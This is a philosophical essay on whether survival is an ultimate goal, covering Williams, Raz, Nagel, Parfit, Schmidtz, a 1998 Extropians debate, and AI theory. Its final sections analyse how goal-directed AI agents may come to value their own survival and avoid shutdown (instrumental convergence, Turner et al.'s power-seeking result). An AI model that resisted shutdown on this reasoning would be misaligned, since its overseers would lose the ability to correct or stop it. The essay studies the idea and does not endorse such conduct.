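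Fischer also asks why boredom should ruin an endless life when it doesn't ruin ordinary lives, which contain plenty of it. Gorman replies that Williams meant boredom as an emotional reaction to having nothing left to pursue, not as ordinary dullness. This reaction is more than the absence of categorical desires, since a Sleeping Beauty who never wakes has no such desires and isn't bored.

This makes Williams's argument more coherent, but steps 1 and 2 remain weak. One inexhaustible desire is enough to defeat the conclusion, and so is an endless supply of small ones. *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin 2014) accepts that Williams may be right about some individuals, and quotes Rosati on people who have limited interests and are easily bored, but finds it implausible that everyone must run out of desires. Gorman concludes that a few people might enjoy living for ever, but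 nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

Whether survival is an ultimate goal doesn't depend much on who is right in this argument. The scientist wants to live forever because there will always be more to discover, so for her survival is a derived goal that never stops being useful. She and Fischer both defend a long life by describing what could fill it, discoveries in her case and pleasures in his example of an immortal, and Williams could accept that as the right sort of reason. A defender of survival for its own sake has to say that Elina still had some reason to take the elixir after she had lost interest in everything.

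Williams's story doesn't refute that claim. Elina is fictional, and she was miserable. Someone who moderately valued survival for its own sake might also refuse 300 more years of intolerable boredom.

### A precondition of good things

In *The value of staying alive*, a chapter of *Value, Respect, and Attachment*, Joseph Raz (2001) argued that life is not good in itself. He held that the value of a person's life comes from its content, meaning her activities, relationships and experiences. If these are good, her life is good for her, and if they are bad enough, it is bad for her. Being alive is a precondition of having any of them, so it is normally good, but only if the content is worth having.

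Ayn Rand also started from the premise that life is a precondition of value, and concluded that life is the ultimate value. Raz accepted the premise but not the conclusion. He endorsed a version of Epicurus's saying that "death is nothing to us", though not for Epicurus's reason, that only sensations can be good or bad.

Raz's "precondition" differs slightly from a means. A ticket is a means to hearing a concert, and the listener can throw it away once she is inside. She can't do that with being alive, because listening is part of living. But both the ticket and being alive lose their value if there is nothing worth hearing.

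Raz left open whether the value of staying alive depends on what a person's future would actually contain or on what it is reasonable to expect. These differ for a patient who has every reason to expect five terrible years but would in fact recover within a month. Staying alive would be good for her if its value depends on her actual future, but not if it depends on reasonable expectations. Only the reading based on expectations can guide her decision, since she doesn't know that she will recover, and it implies that she should reconsider when the prognosis changes.

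In the next chapter, *Respecting people*, Raz (2001) denies that killing someone with a poor future therefore does little wrong. He agrees that if continued life isn't unconditionally good for people, its value to them can't be the basis of the duty to respect their lives. But he concludes that the duty has some other basis, because it doesn't vary with how well someone's life is going.

### The value of simply being alive

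Thomas Nagel (1970), in *Death*, held that perception, desire, activity and thought are goods so general that they make up human life itself. He wrote that people widely regard these as great benefits, even though misery depends on them as much as happiness does. In a revised version of the essay, he added that if we set aside everything that makes a person's experience better or worse, what remains is "not merely neutral: it is emphatically positive". On this view, a life could be worth living even if the bad things in it outweighed the good ones, because experience itself is also good.

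Raz would presumably count perceiving and thinking as part of a life's content. If so, much of his disagreement with Nagel is about whether that content has to be good of its kind. Nagel thought even seeing an ugly street or having a gloomy thought was worth something.

Lee, in *The Neutrality of Life*, argues that Nagel's view has unacceptable consequences however one fills in the details. Lee treats the total value of a life as the sum of two parts, the value of its contents and the value of life itself, and asks how the second part could depend on the number of years lived, t:

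| Value of life itself | Formula | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Grows in proportion to length | a × t | An endless life of grey, neutral experience is better than any excellent life of finite length |
| The same for every life | b | One minute of unimaginable suffering can be worth living |
| Rises towards a limit | c × t / (t + n) | One of these problems, or a milder form of both |

The minute of suffering comes from compressing a longer life. Suppose life itself adds the same value b to every life, and this makes a bad life of 73 years just worth living. Then a life that packs the same total badness into one minute is worth living too. That minute would be about 38 million times as bad as an average minute of the long life.

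The third formula looks more promising. Here c is the most that life itself can add, and n is the number of years it takes to add half of that. Lee tries n = 73. A 73-year life gets c/2 from life itself, so the worst such life worth living has contents just above −c/2. A good life of the same length, with contents just under c/2, has a total just under c. An endless grey life gets c, so it would be slightly better than the good life. A one-year life gets c/74, so it could be worth living even if it were nearly twice as bad, on average, as the bad long life. A larger n makes the grey life look better still, while a smaller n makes it easier for short, terrible lives to be worth living.

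This is a good argument against Nagel's view that being alive is "emphatically positive", but it is much weaker against the view that being alive is worth a little. Suppose the contents of a good 73-year life are worth 100 and life itself can never add more than 5. With n = 73, the good life totals 102.5 and the endless grey life is worth 5. Life itself adds about 0.07 to a one-year life, while the contents of an average year of the good life are worth about 1.37. So a year of suffering would be worth living only if it were at most about a twentieth as bad as the good year is good, which doesn't seem absurd.

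Lee concedes that the results are less counterintuitive if survival's own value is very small, but replies that this makes the theory uninteresting. That is true if the theory is meant to show that miserable lives are worth living. But if the question is only whether survival has some value of its own, even a very small value means the answer is yes.

### Preferred, but not good

The ancient Stoics held that virtue is the only good and vice the only evil. According to Diogenes Laertius's summary of their doctrines, they called life, health, pleasure and wealth "indifferent" because people can use all of these well or badly. They still considered life a "preferred" indifferent, and thought it reasonable to choose it unless virtue required something else.

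Like Spinoza long afterwards, the Stoics thought that an animal's first impulse is to preserve itself. But they thought that a person should grow up to value wisdom more than this impulse. In Cicero's *On Ends*, the Stoic spokesman Cato says that our natural impulses introduce us to wisdom, much as a friend might introduce us to someone we come to value more than the friend.

For the Stoics, virtue has what philosophers now call lexical priority over life, meaning that no amount of life makes up for any loss of virtue. When virtue isn't at stake, a Stoic can still choose based on survival. She could even prefer survival for its own sake, as Diogenes Laertius reports the Stoics did with some indifferents (things neither good nor bad), but it couldn't be the goal that gives her life its worth.

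Cato, speaking for the Stoics, says that a person should decide whether to stay alive by weighing the natural advantages and disadvantages she has or expects, such as health and sickness. A wise person might therefore have reason to die although she is perfectly happy, while a miserable fool has reason to live. Plutarch thought this absurd. It follows from the Stoic view that happiness depends only on virtue and that a longer life wouldn't increase it, but most people would take it as a reason to doubt that virtue is the only good.

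### Whether identity matters

Derek Parfit questioned what people want when they want to survive. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined that surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body, and that either half can support his whole mental life. He would survive if only one transplant worked, but if both worked, there would be two people with his memories, character and plans. He couldn't be identical to both, because they are different people, and neither is a better candidate than the other. So it seems he would have ceased to exist.

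But the original person's relation to each resulting person is the same as it would have been if the other transplant had failed. Parfit asked how a double success could be a failure. He concluded that psychological connection and continuity are what matter in survival, not identity. Connections include remembering earlier experiences and carrying out earlier intentions, and overlapping connections make continuity possible.

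David Lewis replied that there were two people all along, who shared one body until the operation. Each of them survives, so we can keep the idea that identity matters. But many find it harder to believe that there were two people before the operation than to accept Parfit's conclusion.

If Parfit is right, an agent whose ultimate goal is its own existence has chosen the wrong goal. But he didn't show that survival is only a means. Someone could want psychological continuity for its own sake, and then they wouldn't object to being replaced by someone psychologically continuous with them. This goal could also be met to different degrees, since a person has fewer direct psychological connections to herself in fifty years than to herself tomorrow. After 300 years, Elina may have had so few connections to the woman who first drank the elixir that the younger woman had little reason to be concerned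 for the older one.

In *Nothing matters in survival*, Rachels and Alter (2005) take the more extreme position that no one has a special reason to care about her own future as opposed to someone else's. They don't base this on any theory of what persons are. If they are right, my survival can't be a goal that I in particular ought to have. They reject various arguments against their view and then appeal to its simplicity. Simplicity seems a weak reason to give up something almost everyone believes, even if the opposing arguments fail.

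### Acquiring something to live for

In *Choosing Ends*, David Schmidtz (2008) accepts that most people start out with survival as an ultimate goal, which they don't choose and need no reason to have. But he argues that this goal gives them a reason to acquire other goals, and that acquiring those goals changes what survival is to them.

Schmidtz starts from a puzzle about how anyone could rationally choose an ultimate goal. If Kate chooses to become a surgeon for the sake of something else, surgery seems to be a derived goal. Schmidtz answers that her reason for choosing a goal can differ from her reason for pursuing it. As a teenager, Kate wanted a career but didn't know which. Choosing surgery satisfied that wish, and since then she has pursued surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls settling on a career a "maieutic" end, from the Greek for midwifery, because achieving it brings another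 goal into being.

The difference becomes clear when the original purpose goes away. If Kate practised surgery only for prestige and stopped caring about prestige, she would lose her reason to be a surgeon. But her wish to settle on a career went away because she fulfilled it, and she still has her reasons for operating on patients.

Schmidtz thinks the broadest maieutic end is finding something to live for, and that this end and survival support each other. People who have something to live for are more determined to survive, so someone who wants to survive has reason to find something to live for. Once she finds it, she needs to stay alive to pursue it, so she has a reason to survive as well as an instinct.

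She can't rely on the instinct alone, because the will to live varies in strength. When staying alive takes all of someone's time, she doesn't need other goals. When it becomes easy, she may notice that she isn't surviving for anything, and her commitment will start to weaken. Schmidtz compares this with Ulysses and the Sirens. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast because he expects their song to destroy his desire to survive. If he expected it to destroy only his taste for broccoli, he would just plan to eat something else.

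Schmidtz doesn't think the circle is vicious, because each link is a factual claim about what leads to what. The circle would therefore break if one of those claims were false. Whether having things to live for helps people survive is a question for psychology, and some goals, such as climbing dangerous mountains, probably don't help. He acknowledges that the argument doesn't work for someone who has no desire to live, unless another desire, such as a wish for happiness or a dislike of boredom, takes its place. This makes survival less special than it first appears, since any of several desires could have led to the same goals.

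Schmidtz uses the death of Kate's husband to answer the objection that her goals are still only means to having something to live for. If she had loved him only to have someone to live for, she should now drop her devotion and look for a substitute. She can't, because she had come to love him in particular. Unlike a derived goal, a goal held for its own sake can outlast its usefulness, and it may become at least as important to her as survival.

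### Permanent unconsciousness

Nagel compared dying now with falling into a coma now and dying twenty years later without waking up. He thought almost everyone would be indifferent between them, all else being equal. The coma keeps the organism alive for twenty years, so anyone whose ultimate goal is the organism's survival should strongly prefer it.

None of the other views gives a reason to choose the coma. The coma has none of the content Raz values or the experience Nagel values, and the patient can't pursue any project or exercise any virtue. The psychological continuity Parfit describes has also ended. A patient could still have a derived reason to prefer the coma. For example, a pregnant woman might want doctors to keep her body alive for the child's sake until they can deliver the baby.

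Nagel didn't survey anyone, and some people do want doctors to keep a permanently unconscious relative alive. They may hope the diagnosis is wrong, or believe that human life is sacred, which is different from believing that staying alive is good for the patient. So their wishes are not clear evidence that people value bare survival for themselves.

The interruption of consciousness doesn't explain why the coma is worthless. Nagel observed that people are attracted to the idea of being frozen for 300 years and then waking, because from the inside this would seem like a continuation of their lives. People also want to keep more than consciousness. Nagel described an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the mental condition of a contented infant. The man is awake, looked after and free from care, but most people would still think something terrible had happened to him.

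The coma is strong evidence against valuing the organism's survival for its own sake, but it doesn't count against valuing conscious survival. Lee's grey life is a better test of that second view because it contains experience and nothing else.

### Dying for a cause

A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades loses his conscious life as well as his body. This is a mistake if survival is the supreme goal, but not necessarily on Williams's view. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a chapter that discusses Williams, explains that the projects that give someone a reason to live may be altruistic or require self-sacrifice. A man who lives for his children usually has a reason to avoid death, but he has a reason to accept it if only his death can save them.

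Schmidtz (2008), in *Reasons for Altruism*, explains how someone who began by wanting to survive could come to care about others enough to die for them. Caring about other people gives her more to live for, but only if she cares enough not to drop them as soon as they become a danger to her. So she accepts a small risk that she will one day prefer to die for them. Schmidtz cites Gregory Kavka's point that accepting a risk of death can be rational even when accepting certain death would not be.

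When the grenade lands, death is no longer a small risk. If the person facing it still cared only about survival, she should run, even though making friends had been sensible. Schmidtz answers that she now cares more about her comrades than about her life, so running away would be irrational given what she wants. He doesn't count her death as a self-sacrifice, because she gives up something she values less for something she values more.

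Schmidtz admits that the reasons for having a principled character in ordinary life may not be reasons to fall on a grenade, and that someone in an emergency might find herself able to reject her commitments. He thinks she would then discover that they had been superficial. His other example is Socrates, who accepted execution at seventy because escaping would have violated the principles he had lived by. Escape would have given Socrates a few more years as a fugitive, and Schmidtz doubts that they would have improved his life as a whole.

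Such deaths don't show that survival was worth nothing to the people who died. We admire the soldier partly for what he gave up, and part of that loss may have been life itself, apart from anything he would have done with it.

### One goal among several

Both cases are therefore compatible with survival being one ultimate goal among several. Lee lists philosophers, including Frankena, who have held that life is intrinsically valuable, and others who have agreed with Nagel that life itself adds to the value of a person's life. A person can have many derived reasons to stay alive and still want survival for its own sake, just as Aristotle noticed that people want honour both for itself and as a means.

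Survival is plausible as an ultimate goal only if the goal is modest. It should be conscious survival, given the coma case, and it should have limited weight, given the case of Lee's endless grey life. Other goals must also be able to outweigh it, as in the soldier's case.

Survival as an ultimate goal should be detectable only when a person's other goals are gone, and even then it is hard to detect. Suppose a woman's projects have all failed and she still wants to live. She may value being alive, or she may expect to find new projects, which is a good derived reason to stay alive. To tell these apart, we would have to offer her one more day of conscious but neutral experience, with no chance of anything new and no effect on anyone else. Raz's view implies that she has no reason to accept. If she accepted anyway because she would rather be alive, she would be treating survival as an ultimate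 goal, and it is hard to see what mistake she would be making.

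## The 1998 mailing-list debate on survival and evolution

In December 1998, members of the Extropians mailing list argued about whether wanting to survive for its own sake might be a mistake if people want it only because the desire helped their ancestors reproduce. The list was a forum for people who hoped technology would free humans from their biological limits. Its members were discussing whether the "Singularity", the creation of intelligence far greater than human, would be worth having if it killed everyone.

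Yudkowsky, who wanted to bring about the Singularity, had written that his allegiance was to the Singularity first and humanity second. In a post titled *Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?*, Paul Hughes (1998) replied that if forced to choose, he would choose survival over logic every time, and that he would accept logical conclusions only if he continued to exist. On this view, no amount of anything else can outweigh survival.

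Hughes mentioned at least three dangerous situations in which his gut instinct had saved his life against all logical objections. His experience suggests that instinct can be a better guide to staying alive than reasoning, but it doesn't show that staying alive is the right aim. He most wanted to preserve his conscious self rather than his body, and he would have welcomed a higher intelligence that transformed his ego but not one that deleted it.

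### Puppet strings

The same day, Yudkowsky answered that anyone who made survival his first priority was "just embracing a set of genetic puppet strings". He thought human motivation was left over from hunter-gatherer tribes and served evolution's goals, not ours. He hoped that goals could be correct or incorrect, as perceptions can, so that choosing the wrong goal would be like hallucinating.

The metaphor doesn't fit Hughes well. Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common when the organisms that have them leave more descendants. It isn't an agent and has no goals. Hughes hoped to become "a post-biological being", and a mind that lived on in a machine without having children would do nothing to spread his genes.

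A more careful version of the argument would be:

1. People want to survive because ancestors who wanted to survive left more descendants.
2. That would have happened whether or not survival was good in itself.
3. So the fact that people want to survive is no evidence that it is good in itself.

This is a reasonable argument, and it weakens any defence of survival that relies on how strongly people feel its value. But it doesn't show that survival lacks value. Similarly, a stopped clock showing three o'clock gives no evidence about whether it is three.

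In February 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that he was trying to abolish his survival instinct, because a product of evolution was statistically very unlikely to match the right thing to do. That could be true if there are a great many possible right answers, all about equally likely, but then any particular goal is unlikely to be right, including creating a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human's). In the same post he said that joy was more likely to be good than pain, but he didn't explain why he trusted people's preference for joy, which also evolved, more than their wish to live.

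### Applying the argument to reason

In *Singularity of another kind*, Hughes applied the same argument to Yudkowsky's logic. He argued that it also came from a brain, so its origins were just as arbitrary, and "pure logic" was really "neuro-logic". Hughes was more certain of his own awareness than of anything else, so he preferred to err on the side of preserving it.

If evolutionary origins discredited everything the brain produces, they would also discredit the theory of evolution, on which the argument depends. Yudkowsky replied that doubt on this scale makes rational debate impossible. Plato could have used such doubt to dismiss the evidence for atoms and go on believing in four elements, since he could see earth, air, fire and water.

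A difference between beliefs and wishes also favours Yudkowsky. Selection has favoured fairly accurate perception, because an animal that correctly perceives the edge of a cliff tends to outlive one that doesn't, and people can correct their remaining mistakes by measuring things. But wanting to live tends to prolong an animal's life whether or not that life is good. So an evolutionary origin is a better reason to doubt our values than to doubt our everyday reasoning.

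Yudkowsky, however, was reasoning about what is objectively right, where, unlike with cliffs, neither selection nor measurement provides an obvious check. Hughes had good grounds to distrust Yudkowsky's conclusions. But if we can't trust either our reasoning or our instincts on this question, that isn't a reason to side with instinct.

Hughes's appeal to certainty doesn't help him either. Yudkowsky said he was more certain that the Second World War had happened than that superintelligence was possible, but everyone knew that superintelligence was preferable. He put the probability that the Singularity would be good at 98% and the probability that human awareness was good at 40%, assuming that anything was good. He asked whether Hughes was 99.9% certain that his awareness was good, not just that it existed. The question is fair, though Yudkowsky's own percentages seem to be guesses.

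Hughes also said that all he had left was his awareness and his ability to choose, and that he chose life. This position is stronger because it only states what he wants. Explaining how he came to want life doesn't show that he doesn't want it, or that he should stop wanting it.

### Whether an arbitrary origin matters

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), then at the London School of Economics, joined the discussion on 4 December. He granted that the desire to survive might be an arbitrary effect of evolution, but asked "so what?", arguing that the laws of physics may be arbitrary too and are still real. He added that "moral" and "good" are words in a human language, so it would be no surprise if their meaning had something to do with human concerns.

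Yudkowsky answered that he feared the desire was wrong as well as arbitrary. He rewrote Bostrom's paragraph as a defence of a flat Earth written 500 years earlier, on the grounds that "real" and "true" are human words too. This is a good reply to the point about language, because people can use words to make false statements about things that don't depend on language.

But someone who says the Earth is flat is wrong about the Earth's shape, while wanting to live isn't a claim about anything. The comparison works only if there is some fact, independent of people, about what they ought to want. Later that day Yudkowsky told Hal Finney, another member of the list, that he didn't know whether such a fact exists.

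Bostrom mainly objected to Yudkowsky's assumption that nobody knows what is objectively moral. He thought everyone on the list knew that it was wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. If people know a few such truths, they may also know that it is better for those now alive to survive. Bostrom felt sure that it would be right to postpone the Singularity by a year if that would greatly improve everyone's chances of surviving it. Unlike Hughes, he treated survival as one important good to weigh against others.

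Yudkowsky would say only that there was at least a 90% probability that torture was "not right", although he said he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. He opposed delay largely because he thought it would give humanity more time to destroy itself. This part of the disagreement was about facts, and someone who cared only about human survival could have taken either side.

They disagreed more deeply about whether to build a concern for human survival into a superintelligence. Yudkowsky said this would be as immoral as torturing children to death. He also worried that a machine with too rigid a definition of "human" might keep people alive forever and forbid them even to relieve their boredom. Bostrom replied that careful safeguards could reduce that risk. Even if putting a premium on human survival were slightly immoral, he thought people should do it "simply because we want to survive".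 He also called it a moral insurance policy, in case human life turned out to have great value.

The insurance argument should appeal even to someone with no particular wish to live, as long as protecting people uses up little compared with what might be lost. Bostrom thought the universe had resources to spare.

### Deriving a goal from none

Yudkowsky wanted a goal that didn't depend on anything evolution had given him. In *The Religion of Arbitrary Value* (1997), he had complained that people who choose their own meaning of life hold a circular belief: they believe it because they already believe it, and wouldn't come back to it if they gave it up. By that test, any ultimate goal looks circular. To avoid this, an agent would have to start with no goals and reach one by logic alone.

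Yudkowsky set out a formal version for Bostrom in February 1999. Together with the conclusion he drew from it about superintelligence, it runs:

1. Start with no goals.
2. Either at least one goal has some value (call this P), or no goal has any (not-P). The probability of P is unknown.
3. If not-P is true, all choices are equally good, so this possibility makes no difference to any decision.
4. So act as if P were true, without claiming to have proved it.
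5. Nobody knows which goals have value, but a superintelligence could find out and would act on the answer.
6. So create a superintelligence.

Step 3 is easy to check. If p is the probability of P, then the difference in expected value between two actions A and B is:

p × (value of A if P − value of B if P) + (1 − p) × 0

The second term is always zero. As long as p is more than zero, its size can't change which action comes out ahead.

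Yudkowsky later criticised his own argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). He had thought of utility as a kind of stuff that outcomes contain, so that a meaningless life contained none. But the same cancellation works if every outcome has a utility of 100. Adding the same number to every utility never changes a decision, so a utility of zero has no special meaning. Step 3 therefore shows only that an agent can ignore any possibility in which it has no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

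### Bostrom's objection

Under the formula, the agent looks at the difference between A and B if P is true, but the formula doesn't determine which is better. Bostrom made this point on 25 February 1999. If we know absolutely nothing about objective values, looking for them might be terrible, so we would have no reason to adopt the search as a goal.

Suppose the search is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 compared with doing nothing. Its expected value is zero, so the agent has no reason to start. Now suppose the agent is 99% confident that the search is worth +10, with a 1% chance that it is worth −1,000. The expected value is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1, so the agent should not search. To recommend the search, the agent needs some idea of how likely and how bad the bad outcomes are, and an agent with no knowledge of value doesn't know either of these things.

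Free information generally can't hurt an agent, because the agent can always ignore it. But Yudkowsky was proposing to create a powerful new agent that would act on its conclusions, and people might not be able to ignore those. Bostrom did not object to the more modest idea of finding out more before deciding. In his first post he had recommended education, research and eventually superintelligence as ways to help humanity work out what to do next, once people had thought through what could go wrong.

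Yudkowsky had partly conceded the point a day earlier. He wrote that an agent obviously needs some knowledge before it can make particular choices, but he expected that knowledge to come from general rules of thumb. His example was the rule that thinking about a goal helps to achieve it. An agent that knew this rule would have a reason to think about the unknown valuable goal. But the rule isn't always true, since thinking about falling asleep tends to keep people awake. Even where it is true, the agent can't use it to decide whether it should build anything.

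Step 5 has another gap. Yudkowsky expected that if saving people really was the moral thing to do, a superintelligence would be bound to do it. Bostrom doubted this, since some very intelligent humans are wicked. A superintelligence might recognise what is good and still have no motive to do it.

Bostrom also rejected the idea that reason alone could require the search. He held that what is rational for an agent depends on its present preferences. If a person has considered the long-term consequences and would most like to spend his life playing the video game *Duke Nukem*, he is rational to do so, though not very noble. On this view, neither Hughes's preference for living nor Yudkowsky's preference for the Singularity was irrational.

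Yudkowsky then questioned whether an agent needs goals at all. That evening he wrote that an AI could make choices without any initial goals, whether or not morality was objective. Soon afterwards, in *Comparative AI disasters*, he called his earlier belief that an AI would keep a goal system well into superintelligence "flat wrong". He now thought goals were just a way of storing decisions to avoid working them out again.

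That describes derived goals well, but Bostrom replied that intelligent behaviour is purposeful action, so anything that acts intelligently has some purpose. A military commander might have no emotions, but he must still know that he is trying to defeat the enemy. Bostrom later described an imaginary robot, RatioBot, that lives on a computer screen. It has a list giving a value to every possible state of its small universe. It simulates every sequence of up to ten moves and takes the one that leads to the highest-valued state. A smarter version looks further ahead and sets itself subgoals.

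The list contains the robot's ultimate goals, and the subgoals are derived from them. The list does not have to give a higher value to states in which the robot still exists.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

During the 1999 exchange, Yudkowsky said that his fundamental values had moved from "eat and sleep and survive" to serving humanity, then to bringing about the Singularity, and then to doing what is right. Bostrom thought the last was almost empty because it sounds like "do what is the best thing to do".

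By September 2000, Yudkowsky had come to think that programmers could give an AI default goals in case there was no "meaning of life". *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008) describes how this change began. He realized that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. At first he thought it wouldn't be particularly right to respect their preferences in a meaningless world. But those people would then have a reason to oppose his project and support one that did respect their preferences. He thought in particular of Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute and would probably prefer not to die. Yudkowsky didn't want to accept help from someone who would have reason to regret giving it.

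This objection undermines step 3. Suppose there is a 20% chance that objective values exist, and that if they do, building a superintelligence is worth 10 more than not building it. Yudkowsky's original calculation enters a zero for the other 80%, so building comes out ahead by 0.2 × 10 = 2. But suppose that the superintelligence would kill a woman who values her life at 5, and that we count her preference when nothing has objective value. The total becomes 2 − 0.8 × 5 = −2, and building is now the worse choice. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that we can measure objective value and personal preference on the same scale.)

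In December 1998, Bostrom had given much the same reason for protecting human survival, which was that people want to survive. Yudkowsky eventually accepted that a wish can matter even if no one has proved that the thing wished for is objectively good.

### Selfishness as a product of selection

In section 4.2 of *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky drew a more defensible conclusion: because natural selection produced self-concern, we shouldn't expect it in minds that didn't evolve. People's goals have much the same structure, but they contain the variable "I", which each person fills in with a different name.

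A designed AI would have no such history. Yudkowsky imagined pointing at a young AI and saying "Look at that!", and the AI turning round to see what was behind it. It might care a great deal about the people nearby without counting itself as another individual whose welfare matters. In his view, self-centred goals are something added to a mind, so this AI would have no self-interest to suppress.

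It could still look after itself. If it broke a toe while crossing a room, it could work out that walking on the toe would make the fracture worse and keep it from crossing other rooms. It would then protect the toe and have it repaired, without needing to feel pain or want to survive.

Yudkowsky considered whether such an AI would turn a useful derived goal into an ultimate one to avoid deriving it each time, using retaliation as an example. An instinct to hit back might make a fast computer respond 0.01% or perhaps 1% faster, but the AI would then hit back even when that harmed its other goals, so the instinct would do those goals more harm than good. Humans gain more from instincts because their brain cells are slow and they have little time to reason in an emergency. Similarly, an AI that made survival an ultimate goal would sometimes protect itself even when that harmed its earlier goals.

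This argument shows that a mind could have goals without wanting to survive for its own sake, but not that any particular way of building an AI will produce such a mind. When Yudkowsky asked in 1999 who would be dumb enough to create an AI that wanted to survive and reproduce, Bostrom suspected that many people would. Even if nobody did, he added, AIs with that motive could evolve if they varied and passed on their differences. Section 4.2 is therefore most convincing when an AI's designers control its goals and the AI doesn't have to compete to be copied.

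Yudkowsky later told readers to treat anything he had written before about 2003 as the work of a kid. That covers *Creating Friendly AI* as well as the mailing-list posts. But section 4.2 doesn't depend on the failed derivation, and others have defended similar ideas since. For example, Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* holds that possible AI designs include some that aim to make paperclips, and contrasts this with the claim that every AI will end up pursuing only its own survival.

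### Self-perpetuation as the only goal

*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* argues that every agent has one ultimate goal, which is to exist. Jamie Freestone's *There is only one goal or drive* gives a fuller and more recent version of the argument. Freestone argues that self-perpetuation is the final goal and that other goals last only if they serve it, because anything that fails to perpetuate itself disappears before it can do much else. AI researchers often say that an AI with the job of managing someone's schedule would protect itself in order to manage the schedule, which Freestone thinks is the wrong way round.

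Freestone's main example is a bacterium that lives in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. Each cell releases a small amount of a signalling chemical, which drifts away in the open sea but builds up when many cells crowd inside the squid. Once the concentration is high enough, the bacteria start to glow. The light hides the squid's silhouette from predators below, and the squid supplies the bacteria with sugar.

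Selection explains very well why these bacteria glow. But Freestone doesn't think that bacteria literally want anything, and holds that even human goals are partly an illusion. If so, self-perpetuation isn't literally a goal either. Freestone also admits that "things that fail to perpetuate themselves tend to disappear" is a tautology. It doesn't show that survival is a goal, just as a sieve that keeps only large pebbles doesn't show that pebbles want to stay in it.

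Some of Freestone's examples count against the conclusion. A parasite can become so virulent that it wipes out its host and itself. An AI with "no drive for its own ongoing existence" might destroy humanity while pursuing some other task, then shut down because nobody was left to run the power stations. Such an AI wouldn't last, but until it shut down it would be pursuing something other than its own survival.

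Selection favours traits that lead to more copies of the genes behind them, so it favours survival only when living longer leads to more offspring or helps relatives who share those genes. An animal that lives for twenty years but has no young and helps no relatives to reproduce passes on fewer genes than one that lives for two years and raises four young.

An organism's wants may be different again. One reader of Freestone's essay pointed out that many people want sex without wanting children. Freestone replied that if enough people separated the two, humans would start to disappear. That prediction about population may be true, but it doesn't mean that those people secretly want children. Similarly, selection could produce an animal that stays alive because it feels hunger, fears heights and dislikes pain, but has no wish to survive. People may also have that wish, but we can't tell from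 evolutionary theory alone whether they do, or how much they would give up for it.

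## Mathematical models of survival and utility

We can use a mathematical model to calculate how much an agent should give up to survive, but only after specifying what the agent wants. If it has a goal other than survival, we can calculate the value of survival as a means to that goal. We can also treat survival as the goal and calculate the value of money or food to an agent that needs them to stay alive.

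### Fetching the coffee

AI researchers often use the example of a robot whose only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a web page accompanying the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarizes the example as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The robot would avoid an oncoming truck without any fear of death, because it can work out that being hit would stop it from delivering the coffee.

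Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 10 to the robot, which succeeds with probability 0.9 if it survives. Its survival is worth whatever difference it makes to the chance of delivery, multiplied by 10:

value of survival = 10 × (chance of delivery if the robot survives − chance if it doesn't)

| What happens if a truck destroys the robot | Chance of delivery | Value of the robot's survival |
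|---|---|---|
| Nobody else brings the coffee | 0 | 9 |
| A poor backup takes over | 0.3 | 6 |
| An equally good backup takes over | 0.9 | 0 |
| Its destruction makes delivery certain | 1 | −1 |

The last case could arise if the robot had to let a heavy door crush it so that someone else could carry the coffee through. It should then choose to be destroyed. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that a robot with no survival instinct might die for its cause more readily than a human would.

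The same formula determines how careful the robot should be. Suppose the direct road carries a 10% risk of a fatal collision, while a detour is safe but so slow that the chance of delivery falls to 0.85. With the poor backup, the direct road gives a chance of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84, so the robot should take the detour. With the good backup, the direct road gives 0.9, so it should risk the collision. The robot takes the detour because its backup is poor, though someone who saw only the detour might conclude that it wanted to live. Once it has delivered the coffee, its survival has no further value for its goal.

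### Why most goals favour survival

A robot with almost any other task would have a similar reason to avoid the truck. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), he held that an efficient goal-directed system would try to improve itself, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid destruction or shutdown, whatever its main goal was and even if nobody had programmed it to do these things.

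Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called a broader version of this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is one of them, because an agent that still exists later can often do more to achieve its goal. Bostrom thought that humans seem to want survival partly for its own sake, but that designers could build artificial agents that don't.

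Bostrom disliked Omohundro's term "drives" because it suggests an urge that the agent feels. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He also made an exception for software that can copy itself, since it may not need any particular copy to last if an equally good backup exists. For such an agent, he thought, preserving its goals would matter more than preserving a particular body.

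Some goals don't favour survival. An agent may want only to destroy itself, or it may have a task it can finish before any danger arises. The thesis allows for these exceptions, but it needs a criterion for what counts as "a wide range" of goals.

### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made this precise for agents in a Markov decision process, a model with a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of reaching each next state after each action. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the most reward over time.

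A simplified case shows why most reward functions favour staying on. An agent can shut down now and remain off for ever, or keep running and then settle permanently in one of three other states. It cares only about the reward in its final state. If we draw all four rewards at random from the same distribution, shutdown has the highest reward a quarter of the time, so it is best to keep running for three-quarters of the reward functions. If there were 99 other states instead of three, it would be best to keep running for 99% of them.

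The proof doesn't depend on a particular distribution. If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any of the three other end states produces a function that makes it best to keep running. Turner and colleagues proved that the same kind of symmetry exists in many environments where something can shut down or destroy the agent.

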